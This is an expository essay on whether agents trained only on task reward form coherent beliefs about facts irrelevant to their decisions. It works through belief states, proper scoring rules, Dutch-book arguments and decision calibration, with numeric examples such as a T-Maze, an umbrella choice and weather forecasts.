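# Do agents trained only on task reward develop coherent beliefs about facts that do not affect their decisions?

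## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A training procedure then adjusts the program so that it earns more reward. The agent learns about its surroundings only as a by-product of learning to earn reward. It is therefore an open question whether it forms beliefs about facts that do not help it earn reward and, if it does, whether those beliefs fit together.

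A maze makes the question concrete. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, use a test of memory called the T-Maze. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and sees a signal that shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. It walks along a corridor 50 or 100 squares long and must then turn one way. The treasure pays 4, bumping into a wall costs 0.1, and nothing else pays or costs anything. Now hang a lamp in the corridor whose brightness drifts at random, and let the agent see it, unclearly, at every step. The lamp has no bearing on the treasure. (Lambrechts and colleagues added drifting quantities of this kind to see whether a trained network keeps track of them.)

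An agent that learns to turn the correct way every time might have no belief about the lamp, or a wrong one. It might even have incoherent beliefs, such as an 80 percent chance that the lamp is bright and a 60 percent chance that it is not, and still collect its treasure.

### Learning from reward in a world only partly in view

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) lays out the textbook model in full. The environment is always in some state. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onward, usually with later rewards discounted.

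Many agents learn values and derive their policy from them. The network in the T-Maze study estimates the future reward for each available action. After every step, the training procedure compares that estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, and adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the gap. Nothing else corrects the network, so an error about the lamp widens the gap only if it changes the estimate of reward.

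The maze is partially observable: at the junction the agent sees the same thing whether the treasure lies up or down, so it has to carry the signal in memory. The ideal content of such a memory is the belief state, the correct probability distribution over the states of the environment given everything the agent has observed and done. If b is the old belief state, a the action and o the new observation, the new probability of a state s′ is

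b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over all old states s. T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, O is the probability of observing o on arriving in s′, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If a move is blocked, it stays where it is. After one attempt to move east, its probabilities of being on the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then sees that it is not on the goal, so the third probability becomes 0 and the others are rescaled to sum to 1, giving 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it tries to move east again and still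 does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

An agent with the correct belief state would gain nothing from further detail about its past, but that belief state may contain far more than the agent needs. In the maze, the belief state covers both the treasure and the lamp. Because the lamp drifts on its own, the correct distribution over both is the treasure's distribution multiplied by the lamp's. An agent can therefore track the treasure perfectly while ignoring the lamp.

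A reward-only agent is one whose parameters all come from training on task reward, which excludes most of the systems that people now talk to. A language model usually learns first to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and its developers then tune it towards answers that people rate highly (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The prediction stage penalises errors about any fact in the text, whether or not the fact is useful. The condition also excludes supplements to reward, such as a predictive loss, which is an additional training signal for predicting observations. Another excluded supplement is a term proposed by Lambrechts and colleagues that would push the network's memory to carry more information about the belief state. The agent may learn a value function, since that predicts only reward. The shape of the network and the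 variety of the training situations may favour some internal states over others, but they are allowed because they are not training signals themselves.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability and changes over time by Bayesian updating, as in the formula above. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), someone is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. These credences are incoherent because anyone who wrote more than six novels also wrote more than five.

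Accuracy is closeness to the truth. Calibration means that credences match long-run frequencies, so about 70 percent of the things to which an agent gives a credence of 0.7 should turn out true. An agent can have some of the three properties without the others. If the lamp is bright half the time, an agent that always gives 0.5 to "bright" and 0.5 to "not bright" is coherent and calibrated but has learned nothing about the lamp's current state. If it gives 0.1 and 0.9 when the lamp is bright, it is coherent but badly wrong. If it gives 0.95 and 0.15, both credences are close to the truth, but they are incoherent because they add up to 1.1. Researchers can also measure the properties separately, as *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) did for accuracy and logical coherence on a single set of questions.

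Researchers can check whether an agent's beliefs are coherent without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it must be either even or odd, so a coherent agent's credences in the two must sum to one. However, properties other than truth can also pass this test. "Most Westerners believe this" behaves much like "this is true" under negation and conjunction, so a probe that finds a coherent pattern may have found a property other than truth.

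One family of arguments for coherent credences starts from the value of being right. If a true belief scores 1 and a false one −2, a person who believes two propositions that cannot both be true scores at best 1 − 2 = −1, and would have scored 0 by suspending judgment on both. Proper scoring rules, which penalise a stated probability least on average when it is one's true credence, support a similar argument for credences. An older family of arguments shows that incoherent people accept bets that together are sure to lose money. Both families depend on a penalty for error. In the maze, nothing penalises the agent for errors about the lamp, so neither family gives a reason to expect training to make its credences about the lamp coherent.

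### Facts that do not matter, and in what way

A fact is decision-irrelevant if no belief about it changes which action is best in any situation the agent meets in training. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Jong and Stone with a closely related notion, policy irrelevance, which roughly lets an agent group together all states that share a best action. Decision-irrelevant facts include different cases that need to be considered separately.

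Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, illustrate the difference with a small grid world. Besides its position, the agent has two variables, Counter and Color, that it can raise at any time. Raising Counter always reduces the reward by 1, while raising Color reduces it by 1 plus the current value of Color. The value of Counter, like the lamp, affects neither the rewards nor the choice. The value of Color changes the penalty for one pointless action but never changes which action is best. A maze version would be a floor tile that shows whether the treasure is worth 4 or 2. The agent should expect less reward when the treasure is worth 2, but should turn the same way in both cases.

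An agent that learns values has a use for the tile, because its value estimates will be off without it and training corrects those estimates. An agent that learns only a policy has much less use for it. The grid world also shows that a fact can be needed to work out the best action even if it doesn't change what that action is. The best move at each horizontal position is the same at every vertical position, but when Walsh and colleagues dropped the vertical position and planned in the reduced world, the standard methods produced a policy that did worse in the full one.

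Some facts don't affect decisions during training but might in a later task. For example, the next maze might have a lamp that glows brighter near the exit. Nothing in the present maze distinguishes a lamp that will matter later from one that never will. Walsh and colleagues wanted to carry a set of relevant features from old worlds to new ones, so they kept any feature that had mattered in at least one old world. They accepted that these features might not be enough if there were few old worlds or the new one was unusual. This kind of irrelevance has practical consequences, because a missing or muddled belief can reduce the agent's reward once the fact matters.

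### What would count as having a belief

Philosophers have no agreed theory of belief, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is itself controversial. Researchers use several standards for belief, so whether an agent counts as having a particular belief can depend on the standard used.

The most lenient standard is that an investigator can decode the fact from the agent's activations. This is done with a probe, a separate model trained to predict the fact from the network's internal activity without changing the network. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), probes used the memory of the network that steered a simulated drone to recover the drone's position and its distance from the nearest intruder. For the agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*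 (2025), simple probes could decode position relative to the centre of the arena but could not reliably decode egocentric orientation, so a probe may fail only because it tests for the fact in the wrong format. A successful probe can also mislead, because its accuracy may not carry over to other statements. Herrmann and Levinstein recall probes that identified true statements inside a language model with more than 80 percent accuracy on a set of common facts, but with only 40 to 60 percent accuracy once the statements included negations.

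A stricter standard is that the agent's actions use the information, which can be tested by interfering with the agent's memory. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) studies an agent that carries a compressed summary of its past from one stretch of experience to the next. Wiping that summary at every boundary removed its benefit on every task, including a T-Maze. In another test, the summary stayed in place but the agent's decisions could not read it, and on one task performance fell to the level of an agent without that memory. Information about the lamp, if the maze agent has any, may always be in this condition, where the agent carries it but no decision can draw on it.

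The strictest criterion for belief is that the agent would bet on the fact. When people choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, their choice shows which they think is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why this fails for language models, which cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. A maze agent does pursue reward, so one could build a side room where the right door depends on the lamp. But the agent has no policy for such a room because it has never encountered one. Training it to use the room would make the lamp relevant to its decisions and change the agent being tested. Training only a small new output on top of the frozen memory avoids this, but that output is a probe of the memory rather than a bet by the agent.

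On some theories, the lenient standard is far too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) explains that functionalists define belief by its causal role. Perception and inference cause a belief, and the belief combines with desires to cause action. A state that the lamp causes but that has no effects of its own fills only half of this role, so on a strict reading of functionalism it is not a belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a more careful, behavioural definition from Ward and colleagues. On this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes the proposition to be true and would act differently if it observed it to be false. If the agent would act the same either way, its belief cannot be identified from its behaviour, but this does not imply that it has no belief.

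An obvious objection is that people have many beliefs that don't affect their decisions. The encyclopedia's example is an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice. Dispositionalists, who define belief by what a person is disposed to do, can answer that the homebody would say so if asked. That answer doesn't carry over to the maze agent, which has only four moves and can't answer questions. Functionalists count potential effects as well as actual ones, so whether the agent has a belief about the lamp may depend on whether some later task could make use of its internal state.

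### Three answers in competition

One answer is that the agent has no beliefs about such facts, so the question of coherence doesn't arise. This answer combines a factual claim, that training removes information about irrelevant things or never builds it up, with the functionalist's claim that information with no effect on behavior isn't belief. Evidence from a probe could refute the first claim but not the second. Herrmann and Levinstein lean the same way on practical grounds. They see little point in using the word "belief" if a model represents truth badly and its performance doesn't suffer. A non-functionalist can also give this answer. On Fred Dretske's account, which starts from internal representations, a state represents something only if tracking that thing is its function. By that standard, the maze agent doesn't represent the lamps, because reward never selected any part of it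 for tracking them.

Others expect coherent beliefs to develop even where nothing rewards them. A network has one set of parameters, so if it learns to combine noisy readings sensibly for facts that affect its reward, it may well process other facts the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but still produced humans who track the truth in some domains. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) likewise allows that internal states could come to play the role of beliefs as a by-product of minimising a loss. This seems right, but the analogy with evolution is strongest where tracking the truth is useful, and the agent gains nothing from tracking the truth about the lamp. To cover the lamp, the argument must also assume that habits learned on useful facts carry over to useless ones. The mathematics doesn't support this assumption,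 since the agent can update its belief about the treasure without changing its belief about the lamp. Whether habits carry over this way in networks has to be tested by experiment.

The remaining answer is that reward leaves such beliefs unconstrained. Two agents could follow the same policy, earn the same reward, and carry different or even contradictory information about the lamp because they started from different random parameters. Unconstrained beliefs would be coherent only by luck, because coherence requires exact relations among credences. The credences in "bright" and "not bright", for example, must add up to exactly 1, and only a vanishing fraction of possible assignments do. This answer depends on a claim about what reward can distinguish, and one can check that claim on paper, starting with an agent that makes a single choice between two actions.

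## Working out which beliefs a single decision rewards

When an agent makes one choice based on its credences and is rewarded according to the outcome, the reward indirectly scores those credences, even though the agent never reports them. A credence that leads to a bad action earns less reward than one that leads to a good action. If we write this score as a formula, we can see which differences between credences affect reward and which don't.

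### Turning a decision into a score

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, start from an arbitrary decision problem. It has a set of possible outcomes, a set of actions, and a loss L(x, a) for taking action a when the outcome is x. For each probability distribution Q over the outcomes, find the action with the lowest expected loss according to Q and call it a_Q. (If several actions tie, pick one and keep to it.) Then charge Q the loss that its action brings:

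S(x, Q) = L(x, a_Q)

This is a scoring rule, because it attaches a penalty to every pairing of a belief with an outcome. To see that it is proper, let P be someone's true credences, and write S(P, Q) and L(P, a) for the penalty and the loss that this person expects. Then

S(P, Q) = L(P, a_Q) ≥ L(P, a_P) = S(P, P)

The equalities follow from the definition of S, and the inequality holds because a_P is the action with the lowest expected loss according to P. So nobody can expect to do better by acting on credences other than their own.

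However, the proof allows ties, which a strictly proper rule does not. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove the same result and connect it to a graph that shows when ties occur. The graph plots the best payoff an agent can expect against its credence in some event. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line, and the graph follows whichever line is highest. The score is strictly proper only if this graph is curved throughout. With a finite number of actions, the graph consists of straight pieces joined at corners, and the same action is best for every credence along a piece. A single choice among the T-Maze agent's four moves therefore can't give a strictly proper score.

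### The umbrella and its cutoff

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, works through a small case. Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and her payoffs are:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| No umbrella | −4 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is c, she expects −1 × c − 2 × (1 − c) = c − 2 with the umbrella and −4c without it. The umbrella is better when c − 2 > −4c, or c > 2/5.

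To turn this into a score, Levinstein rewrites the payoffs as losses of 1, 2, 4 and 0. If it rains, Alice loses at least 1 whatever she does, so he subtracts 1 from both rainy-day losses. This leaves a loss of 2 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 for having none on a wet day. He then divides both by their sum, 5, which removes the size of the stakes and leaves 2/5 and 3/5. Any choice between two actions that depends on one event reduces to this form. If the cutoff is q, the loss is q for acting on an event that doesn't happen and 1 − q for failing to act on one that does.

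We can now score Alice's credence. A credence of 2/5 or less gets a penalty of 3/5 if it rains and none if it stays dry. A higher credence gets no penalty if it rains and a penalty of 2/5 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.41 and 0.99 therefore get the same penalty whether or not it rains, and so do credences of 0 and 0.39. The score is proper but not strictly proper.

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, give a simple formula for how much a mistaken credence adds to expected loss. It adds nothing unless the cutoff lies between the mistaken credence and the correct one, in which case it adds the distance from the correct credence to the cutoff. Suppose the correct credence in rain is 0.3 and Alice's is 0.5. She takes the umbrella, which has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2/5 = 0.28, while leaving it at home has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3/5 = 0.18.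 Her mistake adds 0.10, the distance from 0.3 to the cutoff of 0.4. A credence of 0.95 would also have added 0.10, and a credence of 0.05 would have added nothing.

Widely different probabilities can fall on the same side of a cutoff in practice too. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two sources that answer the same yes/no question. When the sources report 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas give combined values from 0.55 to 0.86. Four of them lead to the same decision at a cutoff of 1/2, so counting correct decisions at that cutoff could not distinguish them.

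### Schervish's theorem

Payoffs can vary from one occasion to the next. For example, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth buying whenever the agent's credence in rain is higher than the ticket's price. Each price is therefore a different cutoff, and an agent that is offered tickets at many prices needs its credence to be on the right side of each one.

Levinstein weights each of those cutoffs by the probability of facing it times the average stakes when it comes up. He imagines an agent that is equally likely to face a decision with cutoff 1/2 and stakes of 1 or a decision with cutoff 2/3 and stakes of 15, which gives weights of 0.5 and 7.5. Suppose the correct credence is 0.6. An agent with a credence of 0.4 gets the first decision wrong, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent with a credence of 0.7 gets the second wrong, for an expected loss of 7.5 × (2/3 − 0.6) = 0.5,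 which is ten times as large even though 0.7 is closer to the correct credence.

When the cutoff could be any number between 0 and 1, a weight function m(q) takes the place of the separate weights. The resulting theorem comes from the statistician Mark Schervish, who was looking for ways to compare forecasters (Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*). In Levinstein's version, a credence c in an event receives these penalties:

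- if the event happens, g₁(c) = ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, taken from c to 1
- if it doesn't, g₀(c) = ∫ q m(q) dq, taken from 0 to c

If the event happens, the agent wrongly failed to act at every cutoff q above c, and each mistake adds a loss of 1 − q. If it doesn't happen, the agent wrongly acted at every cutoff q below c, and each mistake adds a loss of q. The integrals add up these losses. The result is always a proper score, and apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score comes from some choice of weights.

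The score is strictly proper if m is positive everywhere except on a set of cutoffs with total length zero. If m were zero between 0.6 and 0.7, moving a credence from 0.61 to 0.69 would change neither integral, so the two credences would receive the same penalty whatever happens. If there are no gaps, any error spans some cutoffs with positive weight, and each of them adds to the expected penalty. The exact condition, given by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, is slightly weaker and requires only that every interval of cutoffs have some weight. Positive weights on the fractions alone would be enough, since every interval contains fractions.

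Two familiar scores come from simple choices of the weight m(q). If m(q) = 2 for every cutoff, the integrals are (1 − c)² and c², which give the Brier score, the squared distance between the credence and the truth. This score suits someone who will be offered a ticket at a price drawn uniformly from the whole range. If m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), one factor cancels in each integral and the penalties are −ln c and −ln(1 − c), which give the logarithmic score. It suits someone whose important decisions have cutoffs near 0 or 1.

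Real decisions rarely match either score exactly. Levinstein points out that a homeowner would pay much more for insurance if the chance of a fire were 0.01 than if it were 0.0001, and the logarithmic score is similarly sensitive to that difference. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't affect what the homeowner does, even though it can change the logarithmic score substantially.

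The choice of weights can change which of two forecasters looks better. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its logarithmic score was worse, infinite against Trinity's 0.587, because it had at least once ruled out something that then happened. Each ranking is right for a different mix of decisions.

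Weights also determine which evidence is worth having. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice is 50 percent confident that her team will win. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20 percent chance of learning the result. Under the Brier score, she should find out who is pitching, because her expected penalty would be 0.1875 rather than 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, she should take the chance of learning the result, because her expected penalty would be about 0.55 rather than 0.56. If her only decision were whether to take an umbrella, and her credence in rain were 0.3, a forecast that could only move it to 0.25 or 0.35 would be worth nothing to her. Likewise, if the maze agent had to turn its head to see the lamp, it would gain no reward by looking.

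### Propositions that no decision depends on

Levinstein scores an agent's credences in many propositions by adding up the scores for each proposition, each with its own weight function. People are far more likely to face a bet on rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so he gives rain more weight. He also allows that an agent may never face a bet on some propositions. For these, m is zero at every cutoff, so both integrals are zero whatever the credence.

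If the grains of sand are such a case, every pair of credences in "odd" and "even", including the incoherent pairs, gets a penalty of zero. The same is true of the lamp in the maze.

In the same way, a decision can leave most of an agent's beliefs about a relevant subject, such as the weather, undetermined. Levinstein observes that someone might take an umbrella for snow as well as for rain, in which case the decision is a bet on "rain or snow". If the two never occur together, only the sum of the agent's credences in them matters. An agent that gives 0.30 to rain and 0.20 to snow will act like one that gives 0.05 to rain and 0.45 to snow.

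### An incoherent agent that acts correctly

Now consider an agent whose credences are 0.45 in rain and 0.9 in dry weather, which are incoherent because they add up to 1.35. The agent can buy a rain ticket for 0.4 and a dry ticket for 0.5, each paying 1 if it wins, so its cutoffs are 0.4 on rain and 0.5 on dry weather. It buys both tickets, because each credence is above its cutoff. A coherent agent with credences of 0.45 in rain and 0.55 in dry weather also buys both. Each agent pays 0.9 and collects 1, a profit of 0.1 whatever the weather, so no amount of training on these tickets could favour one over the other.

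The incoherent agent buys a new ticket on dry weather at 0.7, and the coherent agent doesn't. If the chance of dry weather is 0.55, buying loses 0.7 with probability 0.45, an expected loss of 0.315. Declining gives up a gain of 0.3 with probability 0.55, an expected loss of 0.165. The incoherent agent's excess loss is therefore 0.15 in stake-free units, which is the difference between 0.55 and 0.7, as Reid and Williamson's formula predicts.

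That figure measures inaccuracy, and it depends on 0.55 being correct. If dry weather were 90 percent likely, buying the new ticket would be the right choice. The incoherence shows up in the new ticket and the rain ticket together. The agent buys both for a total of 1.1, and exactly one of them will pay 1, so the agent loses 0.1 on the pair in any weather.

The two original tickets would have exposed some other kinds of incoherence. An agent with credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.3 in dry weather would refuse both tickets and miss a guaranteed gain of 0.1. No coherent agent would refuse both, because refusing the rain ticket requires a credence in rain of at most 0.4 and refusing the dry ticket requires a credence in rain of at least 0.5.

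Schervish and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. If a set of credences has the best possible expected score under some probability distribution, no alternative can beat it in every outcome, even if the credences are incoherent. If no such distribution exists, then under mild conditions some alternative does beat it in every outcome, though that alternative may have to be randomised. In one of their examples, the scoring rule treats all credences above 1/2 alike, and a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.7 to its opposite. No alternative beats these incoherent credences in both outcomes. Reward can therefore remove incoherence that produces actions no coherent agent would take, but not incoherence that leads to the same actions as some coherent set of credences.

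This example assumed that each decision uses only one credence, but an agent might use both. For the umbrella, it would multiply the 3 it could lose in the rain by its credence of 0.45 in rain, and the 2 it could lose on a dry day by its credence of 0.9 in dry weather. Since 1.35 is less than 1.8, it would leave the umbrella at home, whereas a coherent agent with a credence of 0.45 in rain would take it. Incoherence changes the action here, but only through the ratio of the two credences. An agent with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 has the same ratio and would always choose the same way, so reward can correct the ratio without making the credences add up to 1. One could reasonably say that the first agent's credences are coherent but on an unusual scale, so a network's beliefs may be coherent even if its credences don't add up to 1.

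### Whether incoherence must cost something

The betting argument for coherence relies on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are sure to lose money overall. The agent above would pay up to 0.45 for a rain ticket and up to 0.9 for a dry ticket. Someone who sold it both tickets at those prices would collect 1.35 and pay back 1, for a certain profit of 0.35.

In the formal definition of coherence, an opponent chooses the propositions, the size of each bet, and whether the agent buys or sells. An agent trained only on task reward may have no such opponent. If its environment only ever offers a rain ticket at 0.4 and a dry ticket at 0.5, nobody is looking for prices at which its credences would guarantee it a loss. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the argument, worried that people might adjust their stated credences to outguess the opponent, and he proposed a second test of coherence, based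 on squared error, that needs no opponent.

The philosopher James Joyce based an argument about accuracy alone on this kind of test. Under squared error, credences of 0.45 in rain and 0.9 in dry weather have a total penalty of 1.1125 if it rains and 0.2125 if it stays dry. For the coherent credences 0.275 and 0.725, the penalties are 1.05125 and 0.15125. These are lower by 0.06125 in either case, so the incoherent agent could become more accurate without knowing anything about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem. If a score is continuous and strictly proper, then for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every state of the world, and no set scores better than a coherent one in every state.

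This argument needs strict propriety. Levinstein illustrates the point with an urn that contains a red, a green and a blue ball, from which someone will draw one at random. If inaccuracy is the total distance of the credences from the truth, then whichever ball comes out, an agent with the absurd credence of 0 in every colour gets a penalty of 1, while an agent with a credence of 1/3 in each gets a larger penalty of 4/3. Pruss (2022) considers propriety fairly plausible as a requirement on scores but finds strict propriety harder to defend.

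The two original tickets fail even a weaker condition, quasi-strict propriety (Pruss 2021). This condition permits ties between coherent sets of credences but requires an agent with coherent credences to expect any incoherent set to do worse. An agent with credences of 0.45 and 0.55 would expect the incoherent credences 0.45 and 0.9 to do just as well, because both sets lead to the same purchases.

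Training on those tickets could even work against the change that Joyce's argument supports. An agent that moved to 0.275 and 0.725 would stop buying the rain ticket at 0.4. If the chance of rain is really 0.45, it would then earn 0.05 less reward on average, even though its credences would be coherent and more accurate.

However, an agent that doesn't know which decisions it will face has a practical reason to care about every cutoff, since it might face any of them. In Levinstein's version of this argument, if Alice treats every cutoff as possible, however unlikely, her weight function has no gaps and her score is strictly proper. This gives a person who doesn't know what decisions lie ahead a good reason to use a strictly proper score.

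Levinstein's argument doesn't show that practical pressure would make an incoherent agent coherent. He assumes that Alice is coherent and maximises expected utility, because otherwise she would be vulnerable to Dutch books. The umbrella calculation relies on this assumption when it sets the credence in dry weather to 1 − c. His argument explains why a coherent agent would value accuracy in a particular way, but we can't assume that a trained network is coherent, because that is the question here.

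### When training sets the bets

Alice's weights express what she expects to face, whereas a reward-only agent's weights depend on how often each cutoff comes up in training and how much is at stake when it does. A bet that was possible but never took place doesn't change the reward, so it can't change what the agent learns. The reply that one might face any bet therefore fails for such an agent unless its training includes a wide range of bets.

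Many environments have few cutoffs. In the T-Maze, the treasure is worth the same whether it lies up or down, so the choice at the junction has a single cutoff of 1/2. The agent needs to know which direction is more likely, but it earns as much with a credence of 0.51 as with one of 0.99. Decision calibration, a standard for forecasts that serve a known set of decision-makers, starts from a limited list of such decisions.

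Even if every cutoff has some weight, the reward for accuracy may be too small to affect an agent's beliefs. Reid and Williamson show that, for smooth weights, a small error e lowers expected reward by about ½ m e², where m is the weight near the correct credence. With a weight of 1, an error of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005. If nearby cutoffs came up only a thousandth as often, the loss would be 0.000005, which random variation in the rewards could easily hide.

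Training corrects an agent in much more detail if the agent learns values. Suppose it predicts the payoff v of taking the umbrella, and training reduces the squared gap between v and the payoff it receives. The payoff is −1 in rain and −2 otherwise, so the best prediction is c − 2, where c is the correct credence in rain. If we read v + 2 as the agent's credence in rain, the squared gap is exactly the Brier score. The agent therefore needs the correct credence to predict its payoff well, whereas any credence above 2/5 is enough for it to choose the umbrella. Learning values doesn't correct its credence about the lamp, because no payoff depends on the lamp.

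Training could even favour wrong or incoherent credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Levinstein's 2018 objection that if the importance of a proposition depends on what the world is like, the score is no longer strictly proper and the accuracy argument fails. Suppose the agent's penalty is its squared error about rain, doubled when it rains. If the correct credence is 0.25, the agent does best with a credence of 0.4, the value of c that minimises 2 × 0.25 × (1 − c)² + 0.75 × c². If its credence in dry weather has an ordinary squared-error penalty, the best value for that credence is still 0.75. The two best credences then add up to 1.15, so they are incoherent.

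To improve an agent's beliefs, a developer can add decisions with other cutoffs or use a proper score as the reward, as researchers have done with language models. Both remedies make the agent's reward depend on a fact that previously didn't affect its decisions.

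## Checking forecasts against a known set of decisions

A decision depends on only some features of a belief, so a forecaster who knows which decisions people will make can get the other features wrong without changing those decisions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a condition that one can test on data. Its example is a company that sells hospitals a program for estimating the chances of various skin diseases from a photograph. The hospitals offer different treatments at different costs, and the company doesn't know all the treatments and costs.

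### What decision calibration requires

Let X be the photograph and p̂(X) the forecast, which gives a probability for each disease. A rule δ turns the forecast into an action, and ℓ is the loss from that action once the outcome is known. Y is the real outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn at random using the forecast's own probabilities. The condition is

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

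The left side is the average loss a hospital would expect if it believed the forecasts, and the right side is the average loss it actually suffers. A forecaster is decision-calibrated for a list of losses if the two sides are equal whenever a loss on the list is paired with a decision rule that is best for that loss or another on the list.

Those combinations include one hospital's losses with another hospital's rule, so a hospital can rely on its own rule. According to the forecasts, its own rule leads to no more loss than the other one. Since the forecasts imply the correct loss for both rules, its own rule is at least as good in reality. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call the two benefits "no surprises" and "no regrets".

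Both are averages over many patients. A hospital can't promise an individual patient that the expected loss is low.

### Sun, rain and snow

Suppose that every day the true chances are 0.5 for sun, 0.3 for rain and 0.2 for snow, but the forecast is always 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. One person goes on a picnic if the chance of sun is above 0.4. Another fits snow chains if the chance of snow is above 0.3. As with the umbrella, the loss is q for a needless action and 1 − q for a missed one, where q is the person's cutoff.

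| | Picnic | Snow chains |
|---|---|---|
| Action chosen from the forecast | Go | Fit chains |
| Loss the forecast implies | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Real average loss | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Real average loss of the other action | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

The picnicker could use this forecast for years without noticing a problem, because rain and snow spoil a picnic equally and the forecast is right about their total. The driver loses 0.06 more than expected and would lose 0.10 less by leaving the chains off. The forecast is decision-calibrated for a list containing only the picnic, but not for one that also includes the chains.

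Calibration of the whole distribution, or distribution calibration, is stricter. For every forecast q that the forecaster ever issues, the outcomes on the occasions with that forecast must occur with exactly the frequencies in q:

E[Y | p̂(X) = q] = q

The weather forecast is miscalibrated, since it snows on only 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 40 percent. Zhao and colleagues prove that distribution calibration is the same as decision calibration for every possible loss. They also show that some weaker standards are the same as decision calibration for a smaller set of losses. For example, confidence calibration checks only the probability of the most likely outcome, which suits people who either name an outcome or accept a fixed loss for saying "I don't know".

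Distribution calibration takes a lot of data to check because each distinct forecast needs its own record of outcomes. If a forecaster states probabilities in whole tenths, there are 66 possible forecasts for three kinds of weather and 8,008 for seven skin conditions.

### Why the number of actions sets the cost

To solve this, Zhao and colleagues consider every loss that involves a choice among at most K actions, reasoning that a hospital rarely has more than a few treatments available.

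A rule for choosing among K actions divides the occasions into K groups, according to the action it picks. Each group has an error vector, which is the average difference between forecast and outcome, weighted by the size of the group. The sum of the lengths of these K vectors is the largest possible gap between the two sides of the condition, for losses of a standard size. The weather forecast never changes, so all the occasions fall into one group. The errors are 0 for sun, −0.2 for rain and +0.2 for snow, which gives a vector of length 0.28.

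This calculation needs K averages, however many distinct forecasts there are. The investigator must still consider every possible rule, but the same sample can be used for all of them because the rules have a simple form: each divides the space of forecasts with flat boundaries. With C possible outcomes and N observations, the error in the estimate is at most about K^(3/2) × C/√N, ignoring constants and logarithms, and this bound doesn't depend on the number of distinct forecasts.

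This method avoids checking each forecast separately only if small errors are allowed. Two decisions can have boundaries so close together that they differ only on days with one particular forecast. If the condition held exactly for every choice between two actions, subtracting the condition for one decision from the condition for the other would show that this forecast was exactly right, and the same would be true of every other forecast. With some tolerance, errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group.

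Zhao and colleagues show in Proposition 2 how to turn a decision-calibrated forecaster into a distribution-calibrated one for a given decision with K actions. The new forecaster replaces each original forecast with the average of all the forecasts that lead to the same action, so it issues at most K different forecasts. It recommends the same actions as the original, because an action that is best under each of several forecasts is also best under their average. The original forecaster is therefore as good for this decision as the distribution-calibrated one.

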